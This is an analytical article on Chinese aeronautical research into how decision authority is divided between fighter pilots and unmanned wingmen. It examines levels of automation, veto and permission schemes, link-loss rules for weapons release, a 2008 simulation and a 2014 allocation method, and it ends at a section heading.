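# Chinese aeronautical research on dividing authority between pilots and unmanned wingmen

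## What it means to divide authority between a pilot and drones

Manned-unmanned teaming means flying crewed aircraft and drones together on one mission. A drone that takes direction from a crewed aircraft in the team is called an unmanned wingman. (Chinese papers usually write UAV, for unmanned aerial vehicle, or UCAV when the drone carries weapons.) Since at least 2008, Chinese universities, air force academies and aircraft institutes have published engineering studies on which decisions the pilot should make, which the machine should make, and when that split should change.

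Authority here means the right to make a decision or carry out an action without asking the other party. An authority allocation is the rule that assigns each decision to the pilot, the machine or both.

### The pilot's second job

Most drones take their orders from a ground station, and some still need two or more operators to handle the aircraft and its payload, according to *有人/无人机智能协同* ("Intelligent cooperation of manned and unmanned aircraft"), a review by Lü, Ran and colleagues (2024) from Beihang University in Beijing and the state electronics group CETC. They think remote control from the ground is poorly suited to a fast-changing battlefield and that the control station will inevitably move into the air. A crewed aircraft nearby can send new orders as the situation changes, while the drones take risks nobody would want a pilot to take.

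A fighter pilot who directs drones must also fly, watch the sensors, talk to other aircraft and try to avoid being shot down. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework*, name the excessive burden of deciding and operating as the main challenge for pilots who control drones. Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, recalls his own flight tests of collaborative combat aircraft, the American term for unmanned wingmen. He found the moment when a single keystroke changed his job from pilot to something else more challenging than troubleshooting at high speed, and calls it his greatest challenge.

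A pilot cannot fly a whole team of drones by hand. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations with software agents, explains that one person giving inputs in sequence cannot handle a whole team's routes, near-collisions, objectives and lost radio links fast enough to keep up with events. One person can supervise more vehicles than they can control directly, but in field studies reported in the same paper, the workload (mental demand) on one person supervising 100 robots of different kinds repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. A fighter pilot would also have to fly an aircraft while supervising.

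One visible answer from China's air force is the J-20S, a stealth fighter with a second seat. Wu (2026), in *中國全球首款雙座隱身戰機殲-20S擬指揮無人僚機改寫空戰*, a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, summarises what Chinese state media have published about the aircraft. The pilot in front handles flying, manoeuvre and air-to-air combat, while the operator behind supervises the drones through mission-level commands instead of continuous manual control. This reduces the pilot's workload but doesn't determine how to divide authority between the crew and the drones. An order such as "search that valley" works only if the drone works out the details itself, and someone has to settle beforehand which details are left to it.

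Dividing authority also requires planning for link loss, an interruption of the data link between human and drone. An enemy can jam the link, terrain can block it, and a stealthy aircraft may avoid transmitting. Lü and colleagues list finishing the mission under broken communications among the field's open challenges. American trials have at least shown that a team can keep working. *GURU* reports that a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA let one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Drones that can continue without the link still need rules about what they may do on their own.

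### Tasks, authority and control of flight

Suppose a crewed fighter leads three drones, and one of them picks up a signal from an unmapped radar site. This creates three different problems at once.

Task allocation means deciding which aircraft does which job. For example, one drone might go closer for a better look while another jams the radar and a third prepares to strike. A person must make these decisions, or a computer can solve them as an optimisation problem, with fuel, distance, weapons and risk as inputs.

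Authority allocation determines whether the computer's plan is an order or a suggestion. It covers, for example, whether the second drone may leave its route for a closer look without permission, and whether the software may commit the third drone to the strike before the pilot accepts the plan. Optimising fuel and distance cannot settle these questions, because the same plan, down to the last waypoint, is compatible with either rule.

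Flight control covers headings, speeds and the distances between aircraft. The pilot could steer the second drone by hand, or the drone could follow waypoints on autopilot or hold a fixed position relative to the fighter until it breaks away.

These can exist separately. A drone can fly itself to the radar without the right to choose it as a destination. Software can work out the best use of all three drones while the pilot keeps the right to reject the plan. A pilot might even steer a drone by hand but lack the right to fire its missile, if the rules of the operation reserve that right for a commander elsewhere. Weapons release therefore needs a narrow definition that covers only the decision to fire at a particular target and the command that carries it out. It excludes the earlier steps of finding the radar, ranking it as a threat and assigning a drone to it.

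The literature does not always keep the distinctions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system*, treat mission planning, command decisions and formation control as separate technologies. However, Zhang and colleagues compare methods of task assignment by criteria such as solution quality, speed and robustness. These suit an algorithm but have no bearing on who may approve its output. In their review, Lü and colleagues treat authority as part of task and route planning, where one function of a software layer "adaptively" adjusts the control rights of the crewed aircraft and the drone. They give no rule for the adjustment. A reader could easily mistake such a description of planning for an account of what the pilot still decides.

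### The ten-level scale

Many Chinese papers describe how much of a decision is left to the machine using a scale from American human factors research. The scale, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, has ten levels of automation, from the human doing everything to the machine doing everything with no human intervention allowed.

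| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
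| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a team in combat. At level 5, the drone proposes a closer look at the radar site and waits for the pilot's permission. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the pilot vetoes the proposal in time. The two levels may produce identical flights on a quiet day, but they differ when the pilot doesn't answer, which happens often when the pilot is busy or the link is jammed. If the link is lost, a level 5 drone does not carry out its proposal, while a level 6 drone proceeds unless its designers have added a rule for that case, because it cannot tell a pilot who has no objection from one who never received the question.

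Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguish four types of function that a machine can support: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have a different level of automation. The drone in the example might detect and classify radar signals with almost no human involvement, propose a target at level 4 and leave the firing of a missile at level 1. Calling such a drone "highly autonomous" or "human-controlled" describes only part of it.

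The scale's numbers are only ranks, and nothing in the definitions makes the step from 5 to 6 as large as the step from 8 to 9, so an average of levels over several functions has no obvious meaning. The scale also describes how decisions are divided, which is easy to confuse with what the aircraft can do. A drone that can find, choose and hit a radar by itself may still need permission before each step. Lü and colleagues cite the scale in their discussion of how to grade drone autonomy, next to a ten-grade scale from the US Air Force's research laboratory and a nine-grade Chinese scale published in 2011. Chinese reviews also grade the coordination of whole teams.

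Some papers instead describe the human's role in terms of a loop. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese review that covers medicine and driving as well as war, defines a human in the loop as one who makes the final decision and bears responsibility for it, and a human out of the loop as a bystander who cannot intervene. A human on the loop watches the machine, shares decision rights equally with it and can step in. This last category is too coarse here, since it could cover both level 6, where the pilot can object beforehand, and level 7, where the pilot learns of the action afterwards. Notice afterwards may be enough for a change of route, because the pilot can turn the drone round, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

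### Fixed and changing allocations

In a static allocation, the designer fixes the division of authority before the flight, so decisions that require the pilot's input in calm cruise still require it under missile attack. A dynamic allocation can change during the mission in two ways. *What to Automate* (2013) calls automation adaptable if the operator can adjust its level at any time, as a pilot does with an autopilot, and adaptive if the system changes the level to meet the operator's needs.

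*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) points out that an adaptable system adds to the operator's workload by giving them extra decisions to make. A pilot close to overload has to find the time to ask for relief. Even so, the paper cites a 2022 summary of comparative experiments which suggests that people tend to prefer adaptable systems to adaptive ones. An adaptive system doesn't need the pilot to ask, but it needs some way of estimating when the pilot is overloaded. A pilot who misses a change of level may also wait for a question that the drone no longer has to ask.

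Lü and colleagues describe only one adaptive design in some detail, a foreign one published by Roth, Schulte and colleagues in 2020. It separates the pilot, who manages the crewed aircraft's own systems, from a commander, who plans the mission for that aircraft and the drones. A software agent helps both, and its autonomy varies between low and high according to their workload. Lü and colleagues write that Chinese research on human-machine collaboration and interaction in general is at an early stage, with shallow theory and narrow application. They are calling for more research, which gives them some reason to stress the gap, but this is still a frank judgement from people who work in the field.

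*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a study from North Carolina State University, uses the term "invocation authority" for the right to order a change in who holds authority. The human or the computer can hold this right, or both can share it through mutual suggestion and approval. A pilot may hold every firing decision at takeoff but still have little control over them if the computer can reassign them in flight. Such terms have long been confused, and *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (2011) set out to sharpen the distinctions between concepts that had been in the literature for up to 50 years.

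The word "dynamic" can also mislead, because tasks can be reallocated in flight without changing who has authority. For example, software might reassign a strike from the third drone to the first because the third is short of fuel. If the pilot had to approve the old plan and has to approve the new one, the authority allocation has not changed.

### Who publishes, and what the papers can show

Much of the Chinese work comes from a few institutions. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, a civilian university with a strong aviation faculty, produced a 2008 simulation that used four levels of permission instead of ten. The Air Force Engineering University, also in Xi'an, and the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha are military universities. Beihang is Beijing's aeronautical university. A laboratory for electro-optic control in Luoyang works on the sensors and fire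 control that link a pilot to a target.

Some of this research comes from inside the state aircraft maker AVIC, which publishes through its own institutes and factories. *System Architecture and Evaluation Method of Human-machine Collaboration in Flight Control System* (Che, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes mainly from AVIC's flight control institute in Xi'an. Shi and colleagues work at Beihang and at AVIC's Chengdu company, which builds the J-20.

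Few researchers do this work, though. Yao Peiyang of the Air Force Engineering University wrote or co-wrote at least ten of the works that Zhang and colleagues cite, covering threat assessment, task allocation, decision allocation and pilot intervention. When several of these papers agree, it may only be because one group has kept the same assumptions.

Public papers can show which decisions their authors think a pilot and a drone could share, which variables they would measure, and how a scheme performed in their own simulation. Only the abstracts of many papers are public. These usually include the method and a claim that it worked but omit the thresholds and weights it relied on, so a claim from an abstract deserves less confidence than one readers can check against formulas and scenarios.

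No paper of this kind can establish what software flies on a Chinese combat drone. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, reported in November 2026 that Beijing was publicising the first live-fire strike by the GJ-11, a flying-wing combat drone, and its teaming with J-16 and J-20 fighters. But footage of a drone dropping a weapon cannot show who authorised the drop, or at what level. Official secrecy can cover even a drone's role. In December 2026 state television showed two stealth drones before the Zhuhai airshow, and Liang (2026), in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*, recorded viewers guessing whether they were wingmen, reconnaissance aircraft or practice targets. An institute's link to an aircraft factory makes it plausible that ideas from its papers are used in aircraft, but it is not evidence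 that a particular rule was.

### Four questions

Schemes with similar descriptions can differ greatly in what they leave to the pilot. Four questions show how they differ.

1. What can move? A scheme may let the machine take over route changes and sensor pointing but not the choice of targets, or it may put every function on the same scale.
2. What triggers the move? Candidates include the pilot's workload, the threat, the time left to decide and the state of the data link. They can pull in opposite directions, since a grave threat is a reason to act faster and also a reason to want a human judgement.
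3. Who may order it? The pilot, the computer or both may hold this right, and link loss may hand it to the computer by default.
4. How does the scheme treat weapons release? It may reserve the command to fire for a human in all circumstances, or allow the machine to fire under stated conditions. It may also use a word such as "attack" for everything from choosing a target to launching the missile, in which case the allocation of "attack" to one party or the other does not settle who fires.

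## A 2008 simulation with four levels of permission

In September 2008, at an aeronautics congress in Anchorage, Alaska, three researchers from Northwestern Polytechnical University presented a simulation in which one person directs three armed drones. Their paper, *The Simulation of the Human-Machine Partnership in UCAV Operation* (Luan, Xue and Song, 2008), sets out which jobs the person keeps, which go to the drones, and when a job may pass between them. The full text is publicly available.

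The title nearly matches that of an older British paper, *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations* (White, 2001), written at the defence research company QinetiQ. White wrote that people would keep some control over combat drones, however much effort went into making them autonomous. In the abstract, White says that how an operator and a drone share decisions depends on political constraints as well as on the drone's intelligence, and singles out the authorisation of weapons release as a separate topic.

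Luan and colleagues start from similar constraints: the drone's autonomy, international legal obligations, communications and the limits of human cognition. They expect control to move to the drone eventually, partly because a complex battle would need more bandwidth than a control station could get. For the near future, they want a person to stay in the loop because, they argue, everyone has to answer for their own behaviour and combat drones have not yet shown that theirs is acceptable and responsible. They don't explain what would demonstrate this, name any treaty or mention China's official position on autonomous weapons.

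### The operator, the control station and the drone

A control station links the operator to the drones. Its software merges what the drones detect with data from bases, ships and satellites, proposes an assessment of the situation, helps with planning and tries to estimate what the operator intends. The drones fly themselves, monitor their own condition, detect and identify targets, plan routes and avoid threats. When several fly in formation, the lead aircraft also manages the mission for the group.

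The station sends each drone a mission list of waypoints and key tasks, and the drone works out the rest without the operator steering it. Each point on the list comes with a plan for navigation, sensors, communications or weapons. Another kind of plan sets out who may carry out a task and how that authority may change. Each drone therefore takes off with its authority allocation on board, which matters once the link fails.

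A program called the task manager distributes tasks among the three parties, names who will execute each one and changes how they execute it as the situation develops. Luan and colleagues say a change is needed, for example, when communications are intermittent or a new event occurs that the drone cannot handle. The first is a reason to give the drone more authority, and the second is a reason to give it less. The paper has no rule for when both happen at once, for instance if an unfamiliar launcher switches on while the enemy is jamming the link.

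The operator can also reassign a task through the station, within preset limits. Both the operator and the task manager, which is a program, can therefore change the allocation, but it is unclear which setting applies if the operator lowers a drone's authority and the task manager raises it again.

Later work at the same university added other reasons to change a drone's level of authority. In *Management of UCAV's autonomous control level based on process*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2012), writing with engineers from the Chengdu aircraft design institute, tied that level to the phase of combat and the drone's own health. According to the abstract, this reduced ground staff's workload in a simulation. The abstract does not mention weapons release.

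### Manual, permission, veto and autonomous

Luan and colleagues use four levels, while the American scale has ten. They compare their four levels to the arrangement on the X-45, an experimental American combat drone of the time. The levels differ mainly in what happens when the operator doesn't respond.

| Level | Who proposes the plan | If the operator does not respond | Nearest steps on the ten-level scale |
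|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator | Nothing happens | 1 |
| Permission | The drone's system | It waits | 5 |
| Veto | The drone's system | It carries out the plan when time runs out | 6 |
| Autonomous | The drone's system | It carries out the plan without asking | 7 to 10 |

Four levels are probably easier to manage during a mission than ten, but they are less precise. "Autonomous" covers everything from a drone that always reports what it has done to one that ignores the operator altogether. An operator who sets radar searches to autonomous can't tell from the level whether the drone will report back.

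The 2008 paper describes veto as very well suited to the relationship between operator and drone, but with some risk. Veto is attractive with three drones in the air because the operator only has to respond to the proposals they dislike, though this works only if they have also read the others.

### The shift protocol

Luan and colleagues call the rules for this system the "task authorization and shift protocol". The operator sets a level for each task before the mission, and the levels can then change with the situation. The protocol also ranks commands and plans to determine which one a drone follows when two conflict.

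A direct command from the station has the highest priority. In normal flight the drone follows its mission list, but in an emergency the station can take control of the aircraft and its sensors, and the drone must execute these commands as soon as they arrive. When plans conflict, the station's plan takes precedence over the drone's. The reason given in the paper is that the station has better information, drawn from many sources, while a drone of that period could make only partial plans, such as a quick detour around a threat.

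Ranking the station's plans above the drone's is a sensible default, but it ignores how old the plans are. If a missile battery appears beside a route after the station has sent it, the station may have a broader picture than the drone, but its information about that threat is out of date. The paper lists threat avoidance among the drone's jobs, so the drone is clearly meant to be able to dodge. However, the paper does not explain when a detour may override the station's higher-ranked route.

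The division of authority depends most on the state of the link. While the link works, the drone sends the station its target data, condition, and navigation and attack plans, then waits for the operator's response. When the link is damaged, the drone gathers information, assesses the situation, makes plans and acts by itself. Its permission levels rise for "some" tasks, which the description does not identify.

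### An island with twelve targets

The test mission was the suppression of enemy air defences, which means destroying or silencing the radars and missiles that threaten other aircraft. Three drones take off from one base with two guided missiles each and attack an island in a joint operation with crewed aircraft. The defenders have a fire direction centre, three radars and eight surface-to-air missile launchers. The primary targets are the fire direction centre and the radars. Six missiles are enough for one shot at each of these four targets but far too few to attack all the launchers as well, so the drones also have to avoid detection and attack.

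Luan and colleagues designed the system for a commander with three operators, each responsible for three drones, but mainly simulated a single operator. They split the work into three parts. The drones handle communications and flight control. The commander and the operator authorise the use of weapons under the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire). Operator and drone share the remaining tasks flexibly: watching the battlefield and the aircraft, detecting and identifying targets, planning tasks and making tactical decisions.

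The experiment compared three ways of running the mission: flexible control, in which authority over tasks could shift; a high level of autonomy throughout; and as much manual control as possible. The conference abstract calls flexible control "optimal", but the results section reports only that the three arrangements differed in completion time and performance, and that people rated the flexible one highest. The discussion does not state which arrangement was fastest or by how much. It also omits the number of people tested, whom the abstract describes as "several operators" and the results section as "many test pilots". Without a sample size or a measure of how much people varied, readers cannot tell whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

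An operator with flexible control can come close to either of the other arrangements by setting most tasks to autonomous or most to manual. Having the choice should therefore help unless making it takes too much time and attention. An experiment would need to measure that burden, but the paper's discussion does not separate it out. The discussion also leaves open whether a person still authorised weapon use in the highly autonomous runs. If so, those runs were less autonomous than the label suggests. The paper describes its proof as preliminary and its simulation as "a bit rough".

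A similar American experiment shows how fragile such rankings can be. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had one operator supervise four drones on a mission against air defences. They tested 12 people, three at each of four levels of automation, and each person flew one session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13. Scores were clearly lower in the busier session (p = 0.001), but the effect of automation was only marginal (p = 0.076). In the busier session, the operators who did worst were those whose software warned of coming bottlenecks and suggested a remedy. They fixated on problems that might never arrive and kept asking for their deadlines to be moved, which gave them more work.

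This finding appeared to conflict with earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues, which the Chinese paper cites. Those experiments had favoured a middle level at which the drone acts with the operator's consent, and Cummings and Mitchell regarded their own worst level as the closest match to it. They concluded that even a slight change in how a decision aid presents information can have large and unexpected effects. By the same reasoning, the particular screens used in the Chinese simulation may partly explain why flexible control succeeded there, and its failure in another simulation would be only weak evidence against it.

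It is also unclear how far the result applies to a fighter cockpit. Luan and colleagues write that a control station could be on the ground, at sea or in the air, but their operator sat at a workstation, with separate displays for the drones' tasks, the drones' condition and incoming information, and had no aircraft to fly. The design also put a commander above the operator. Luan and colleagues describe no role for the scenario's crewed aircraft in directing the drones. *Cognitive-engineering-based study on key technology of UCAV system*, an earlier paper by Zhang, Song and Hou, had the same setting. According to its abstract, it covers workload and the changing division of functions in a ground control system.

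A single-seat pilot under missile attack would have more reason than a workstation operator to hand tasks over, but less time to decide which ones. Workstation measurements don't show which of these opposing effects is stronger. The rear-seat operator of a J-20S is closer to the workstation operator, since someone else flies the aircraft, but still shares the pilot's danger.

### "Manual and rarely veto"

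Luan and colleagues warn that the protocol must specify which tasks may run under veto. They give the example of weapon authorisation, whose level "is manual and rarely veto". The paper also states that authorisation belongs to the commander and the operator under the rules of engagement, so a human normally decides whether to fire.

It does not put it there in every case. "Rarely" admits exceptions, and the paper gives no conditions for them. They could cover a drone defending itself, a target that will soon disappear, or whatever the operator chose before take-off. The rule also skips a level. One might expect the exception to manual control to be permission, but it is veto, under which the drone fires if nobody answers. (The authors were writing in a second language, and the phrase may be looser than they intended, but it is the only wording they give.)

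The American programme cited for comparison seems to have required human permission only for weapons release. Air Force Magazine (2002) described an operator who would probably supervise three to five drones at once and approve weapons release, while the aircraft did everything else.

Cummings and Mitchell tested roughly what the Chinese exception would allow. At their highest level of automation, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself when a drone was at its assigned target within the right time window. A box appeared on the screen up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the operator could object. Chat messages cancelled some of the targets during the mission, and operators who missed a message could destroy a cancelled target. Across all four levels of automation, this happened once in the quieter sessions and seven times in the busier ones.

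Operators with the veto system and those who fired manually both made more of these mistakes than operators at the two middle levels, but with three people in each group the differences were not statistically significant. The results therefore can't show that a veto is more dangerous than manual firing, though they do show that both can fail when the operator is overloaded. The researchers suspected that the veto group had become complacent and stopped checking the computer's shots against the latest orders. They concluded that such a system may not be feasible where a mistaken action is as serious as wrongly releasing a weapon.

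The Chinese paper also leaves the term "weapon authorization" undefined. It could mean approving one shot at one radar, which would be weapons release in the narrow sense. It could also mean clearing a drone to use its missiles during part of the mission and letting it choose when to fire. Both readings fit the rule that authorisation is manual, but the second lets a person authorise a weapon some time before anyone knows exactly what it will hit. It is also unclear whether the commander and the operator must both agree or whether approval from either is enough.

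### A strike that loses its link

The paper's section on dividing tasks states, "When communication link is interrupted, UCAV executes the plan automatically." This is hard to reconcile with the weapons rule, as a strike on one of the island's radars shows.

Before take-off, the operator puts the radar on the second drone's mission list, with a weapon plan attached, and sets weapon authorisation to manual. The drone reaches the area, detects the radar and sends target data and an attack plan to the station. It then waits, as the protocol requires, but the defenders jam the link before the operator can answer.

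One reading is that "the plan" covers only the route and the sensor work. In that case, the drone flies on, records what it can and returns with both missiles, because no one can reach it to give manual authorisation. This fits the weapons rule and may well be what the authors meant. But it lets the enemy protect a radar by jamming the drone's link.

But the mission list also contains a weapon plan, and a drone that executes its whole list automatically would fire. The protocol could also lead to this, because it raises some levels of authority when the link fails. If weapon authorisation is among them, the outcome depends on how far it rises. If it rises one level from manual, to permission, the drone still waits for approval, which cannot arrive over the failed link. If it rises two levels, to veto, the drone would make its proposal, receive no veto within the time limit and launch the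 weapon.

Suppose the operator had set the weapon to veto from the start, which is rare. The drone could then fire without any rise in its level of permission. The countdown is already running when the jamming begins, and the operator may have pressed the stop button a second too late for the signal to get through. A direct command has the highest priority in the protocol, but the drone has to receive it. Unless the countdown stops when the link is lost, the drone will fire despite the operator's order to stop.

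The time since approval matters as well. The operator might authorise the shot before the link fails, but the drone might then have to circle for twenty minutes to avoid a launcher. By then, friendly troops may have reached the radar, or the commander may have called off the attack. The paper sets no time after which an approval lapses.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) offers a way to sort these cases, though it never bound the Chinese researchers. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may choose when to fire. A launch after link loss could therefore still fall within the definition if the operator's entry on the mission list counts as selecting that particular radar, but not if the drone found and chose a different radar after the link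 failed. The Chinese protocol does not distinguish between these cases, and it allows a drone without a link to assess the situation and plan new tasks.

The Department of Defense also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Under this rule, the approval in the island case would have an expiry time, and the circling drone would have to abandon the attack if the link had not returned by then.

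Two additions to the protocol would resolve most of the problem with the strike. When the link fails, the drone's permission level could rise for everything except weapon authorisation, and any countdown to a launch could stop. Both are easy to write into software, but they would prevent the drone from starting an attack after losing the link, the situation for which Luan and colleagues gave it more authority.

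## A 2014 method for choosing how much to automate each decision

In the 2008 simulation, the operator gave each task a level before take-off, with no stated method for choosing it. *Decision allocation of C2 system based on ULMADM*, an English conference paper by Liu, Chen and Kong of the electro-optic control laboratory in Luoyang, offers designers a method. C2 stands for command and control, here the system through which a commander directs a formation of crewed aircraft and drones. ULMADM stands for "uncertain linguistic multiple attribute decision making", a way of combining verbal ratings from people who are not sure of them. The paper's full text is public, including the ratings and weights, so readers can redo the calculations. In 2014 the same three engineers published *Decision allocation method of intelligent command and control system based on ULMADM* in a Chinese journal.

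Liu and colleagues look for a suitable level of automation for each decision, because too little overloads the commander and too much may cause the commander to lose track of what is going on. They use the ten-level American scale, on which the system waits for the human's approval at level 5 and acts at level 6 unless the human objects in time.

### Five steps

1. Break the system's decision-making down into a full list of functions.
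2. Assign some functions outright to the human or the machine.
3. For each remaining function, have experts rate how much human strengths and machine strengths contribute to it.
4. Turn the comparison into a range of levels.
5. Score the levels in that range against criteria such as workload and cost, and take the best.

Liu and colleagues call step 2 "mandatory" allocation. It covers functions that plainly suit a person or a machine, as calculating thousands of distances would suit a machine. It also covers functions that policies or regulations restrict, such as approving a strike if a national rule reserved that decision for officers. A simple rule allocates both kinds of function, without anyone weighing up advantages.

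The paper covers this step in one short paragraph, although it is the only point in the method where a rule can override a score. Liu and colleagues do not give their rules, name a policy or list the functions that the step removes. They also say that functions are allocated to either the human or the machine, so it is unclear whether a machine may still advise on a function that belongs to the human.

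A mandatory rule can apply only to functions listed in step 1. Suppose a regulation reserves the command to fire for a human. If the designers list "approve the shot" as a separate function, the rule applies to it directly. If they list a single function called "engage target", which runs from choosing a weapon to launching it, someone has to decide whether the rule covers all, part or none of it.

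### How words become intervals

Experts can rarely put an exact number, such as 2.4, on how much human experience contributes to a decision, so they give a range in words instead. The method uses a scale of eleven phrases, from "minimum" through "normal" to "maximum", numbered from −5 to +5. If an expert places the contribution between "comparatively large" (2) and "large" (3), the method records the interval from 2 to 3.

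Liu and colleagues list eight human strengths, including learning from experience, recognising patterns, creativity and coping with uncertain events. The eight machine strengths include fast computing, working without a break and handling several tasks at once. They weight each strength using the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare items in pairs. The lower end of the combined human interval is the weighted sum of the lower ends of the individual human intervals, and the upper end is the weighted sum of their upper ends. The combined machine interval is calculated the same way.

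Much of the result depends on what the two lists include, before anyone rates anything. The lists draw on a 1987 US military handbook and on Liu's own 2010 dissertation at Northwestern Polytechnical University. They count pattern recognition and learning only as human strengths, so a machine that recognised radar sites better than any person would get no credit for it under that heading. Neither list includes responsibility, which was the 2008 paper's reason for keeping a person in the loop.

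### From a comparison to a range of levels

The next quantity is p, the degree to which the experts judge the human better than the machine. If the human's combined interval runs from a to b and the machine's from c to d, then

p = 1 − (d − a) / ((b − a) + (d − c)),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The same formula is easier to read in another form: p is one half, plus the distance by which the human's midpoint exceeds the machine's, divided by the combined width of the two intervals. Equal midpoints give 0.5. If the human's whole interval lies above the machine's, p is 1, and if it lies below, p is 0.

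The method rounds 10(1 − p) down to a whole number and allows a range of one level on either side, within the limits of the scale.

| p | Whole part of 10(1 − p) | Levels to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.6 | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.3 | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 9 | 8 to 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 and 10 |

Liu and colleagues give no argument for this rule. It assumes that equal changes in p should move a function equal distances along the scale, though the levels are only ranks. A small change in p can also add an option that doesn't require the human's agreement. At p = 0.51 the designer considers levels 3 to 5, which all require the human to act or agree before anything happens. At p = 0.50 the range becomes levels 4 to 6, and level 6 gives the human only a veto.

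Experts who are unsure give wide intervals, which pull p towards 0.5. A panel with almost no idea whether a person or a machine would do better will therefore arrive at levels 4 to 6, which include the veto. A cautious designer might prefer to keep the human's approval when the experts are this unsure.

The method also leaves out how well the human and the machine each perform in absolute terms, which its own diagram includes. For step 4, Liu and colleagues draw a chart with human effectiveness along one axis and machine effectiveness along the other, and divide it into six regions. A function that both perform well would sit far from one that both perform badly. But p depends only on the difference between the two, so both functions could end up at levels 4 to 6, even though it might be better not to attempt the one that both perform badly.

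### Grouping targets

The worked example is "targets clustering", which means sorting detected targets into groups. This could show the commander that a dozen separate contacts on the screen belong to one air defence site. Liu and colleagues report p = 0.538 for this function. Multiplying 1 − p, or 0.462, by ten gives 4.62. The whole part is 4, so the range is levels 3 to 5.

The intervals in the paper's electronic text, 1.138 to 2.224 for the human and 0.942 to 2.482 for the machine, do not give that value of p. With these intervals, the formula gives p = 0.488, which makes the range 4 to 6.

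A value of 0.538 requires the human interval to start at 1.383, which could have been misprinted as 1.138. But the individual ratings produce 1.383 only if the creativity rating runs from +2 to 0, and an interval cannot start above its upper end. The intended rating was most likely −2 to 0, or "comparatively small" to "normal", with the minus sign left out by mistake. With that rating, the human interval starts at 0.611, p is about 0.41, and the range is again 4 to 6. It is unclear whether the mistake was made in the calculation or only in printing, and another rating could also contain a misprint.

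The discrepancy changes which levels the experts should have compared. With a range of 4 to 6, they should have considered level 6 instead of level 3. Nobody scored level 6, so the paper's figures cannot show whether it would have been chosen. Little is at stake when the function is grouping contacts on a screen. But the range depends on the sign of one rating out of sixteen, and the same mistake in a more dangerous function would decide whether the experts considered a system that acts if the pilot doesn't respond.

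### Why level 4 won

Three evaluators then scored levels 3, 4 and 5 against five criteria, again with verbal intervals, this time from "worst" to "best". At level 3 the software offers a few groupings, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion once the human agrees. The weights of the criteria were:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.351 |
| Reliability | 0.284 |
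| Situation awareness | 0.227 |
| System cost | 0.074 |
| Decision risk | 0.037 |

These weights add up to 0.973 instead of 1. This doesn't affect the ranking, since every level is scored with the same weights. The paper's intermediate totals are correct for these weights.

For each level, the method combines the three evaluators' totals, giving the middle one a weight of 0.514 and the highest and lowest about a quarter each, which limits the influence of an extreme opinion. It then compares the levels in pairs with the same formula as before. Level 4 beats level 3 to a degree of 0.732 and level 5 to a degree of 0.723, while levels 3 and 5 are practically tied. A final formula turns these comparisons into one score per level: 0.295 for level 3, 0.409 for level 4 and 0.296 for level 5. With three candidates, scores can only range from 0.167 to 0.5, so level 4's lead is about a third of the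 possible range.

Level 4 won mostly because all three evaluators rated it highest on reliability. All three rated it below level 3 on situation awareness, which makes sense because a commander who picks from several groupings has to look at the targets more closely than one who receives a single suggestion. Some other ratings are harder to explain. For the reliability of level 3, one evaluator gave an interval from −2, in the "bad" range, to 0, or "normal", while another gave 2 to 3, well into the good half of the scale.

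The evaluators also disagreed about which level was best. One evaluator's ratings slightly favour level 5, another's clearly favour level 4, and the third's put level 4 just ahead of level 3. Liu and colleagues do not say who the evaluators were or whether any of them had flown with drones, and they did not test the three levels with operators in a simulator. The 0.409 is a careful summary of three opinions, and a trial could still show that commanders group targets faster or more accurately at another level.

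### The weight on risk

Decision risk has half the weight of cost and about a tenth the weight of workload. Improving an automation level's risk rating by ten steps, from "worst" to "best", adds 0.37 to its total, only slightly more than the 0.351 added by one step on workload.

This is defensible for grouping targets, because a commander can notice a bad grouping and correct it. The weight also hardly affects the result of the example. If the weights of risk and workload are swapped, level 4 still ranks first, with a score of about 0.38. A grouping mistake could do harm later, for instance if a civilian lorry parked near a launcher were grouped with it and then added to a target list, but several decisions come between grouping and firing.

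The same weights could give an alarming result for firing a missile, favoring veto over permission even when evaluators rated permission "best" on risk and veto "worst". This would happen if they also rated veto two steps better on workload, because the commander has fewer messages to answer, and saw no other difference. Permission would gain 0.37 from risk, but veto would gain about 0.70 from workload.

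Liu and colleagues might never have used these weights for such a decision. The weights appear in the target-grouping example, and pairwise comparisons for another function could produce different ones. But they do not tell designers to set new weights for each function, and a designer who copied the published figures would be following the only example in the paper. They also do not define decision risk, which could mean the danger to civilians, the danger to the mission or the chance of a wrong answer.

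### What would keep a lethal function with a human

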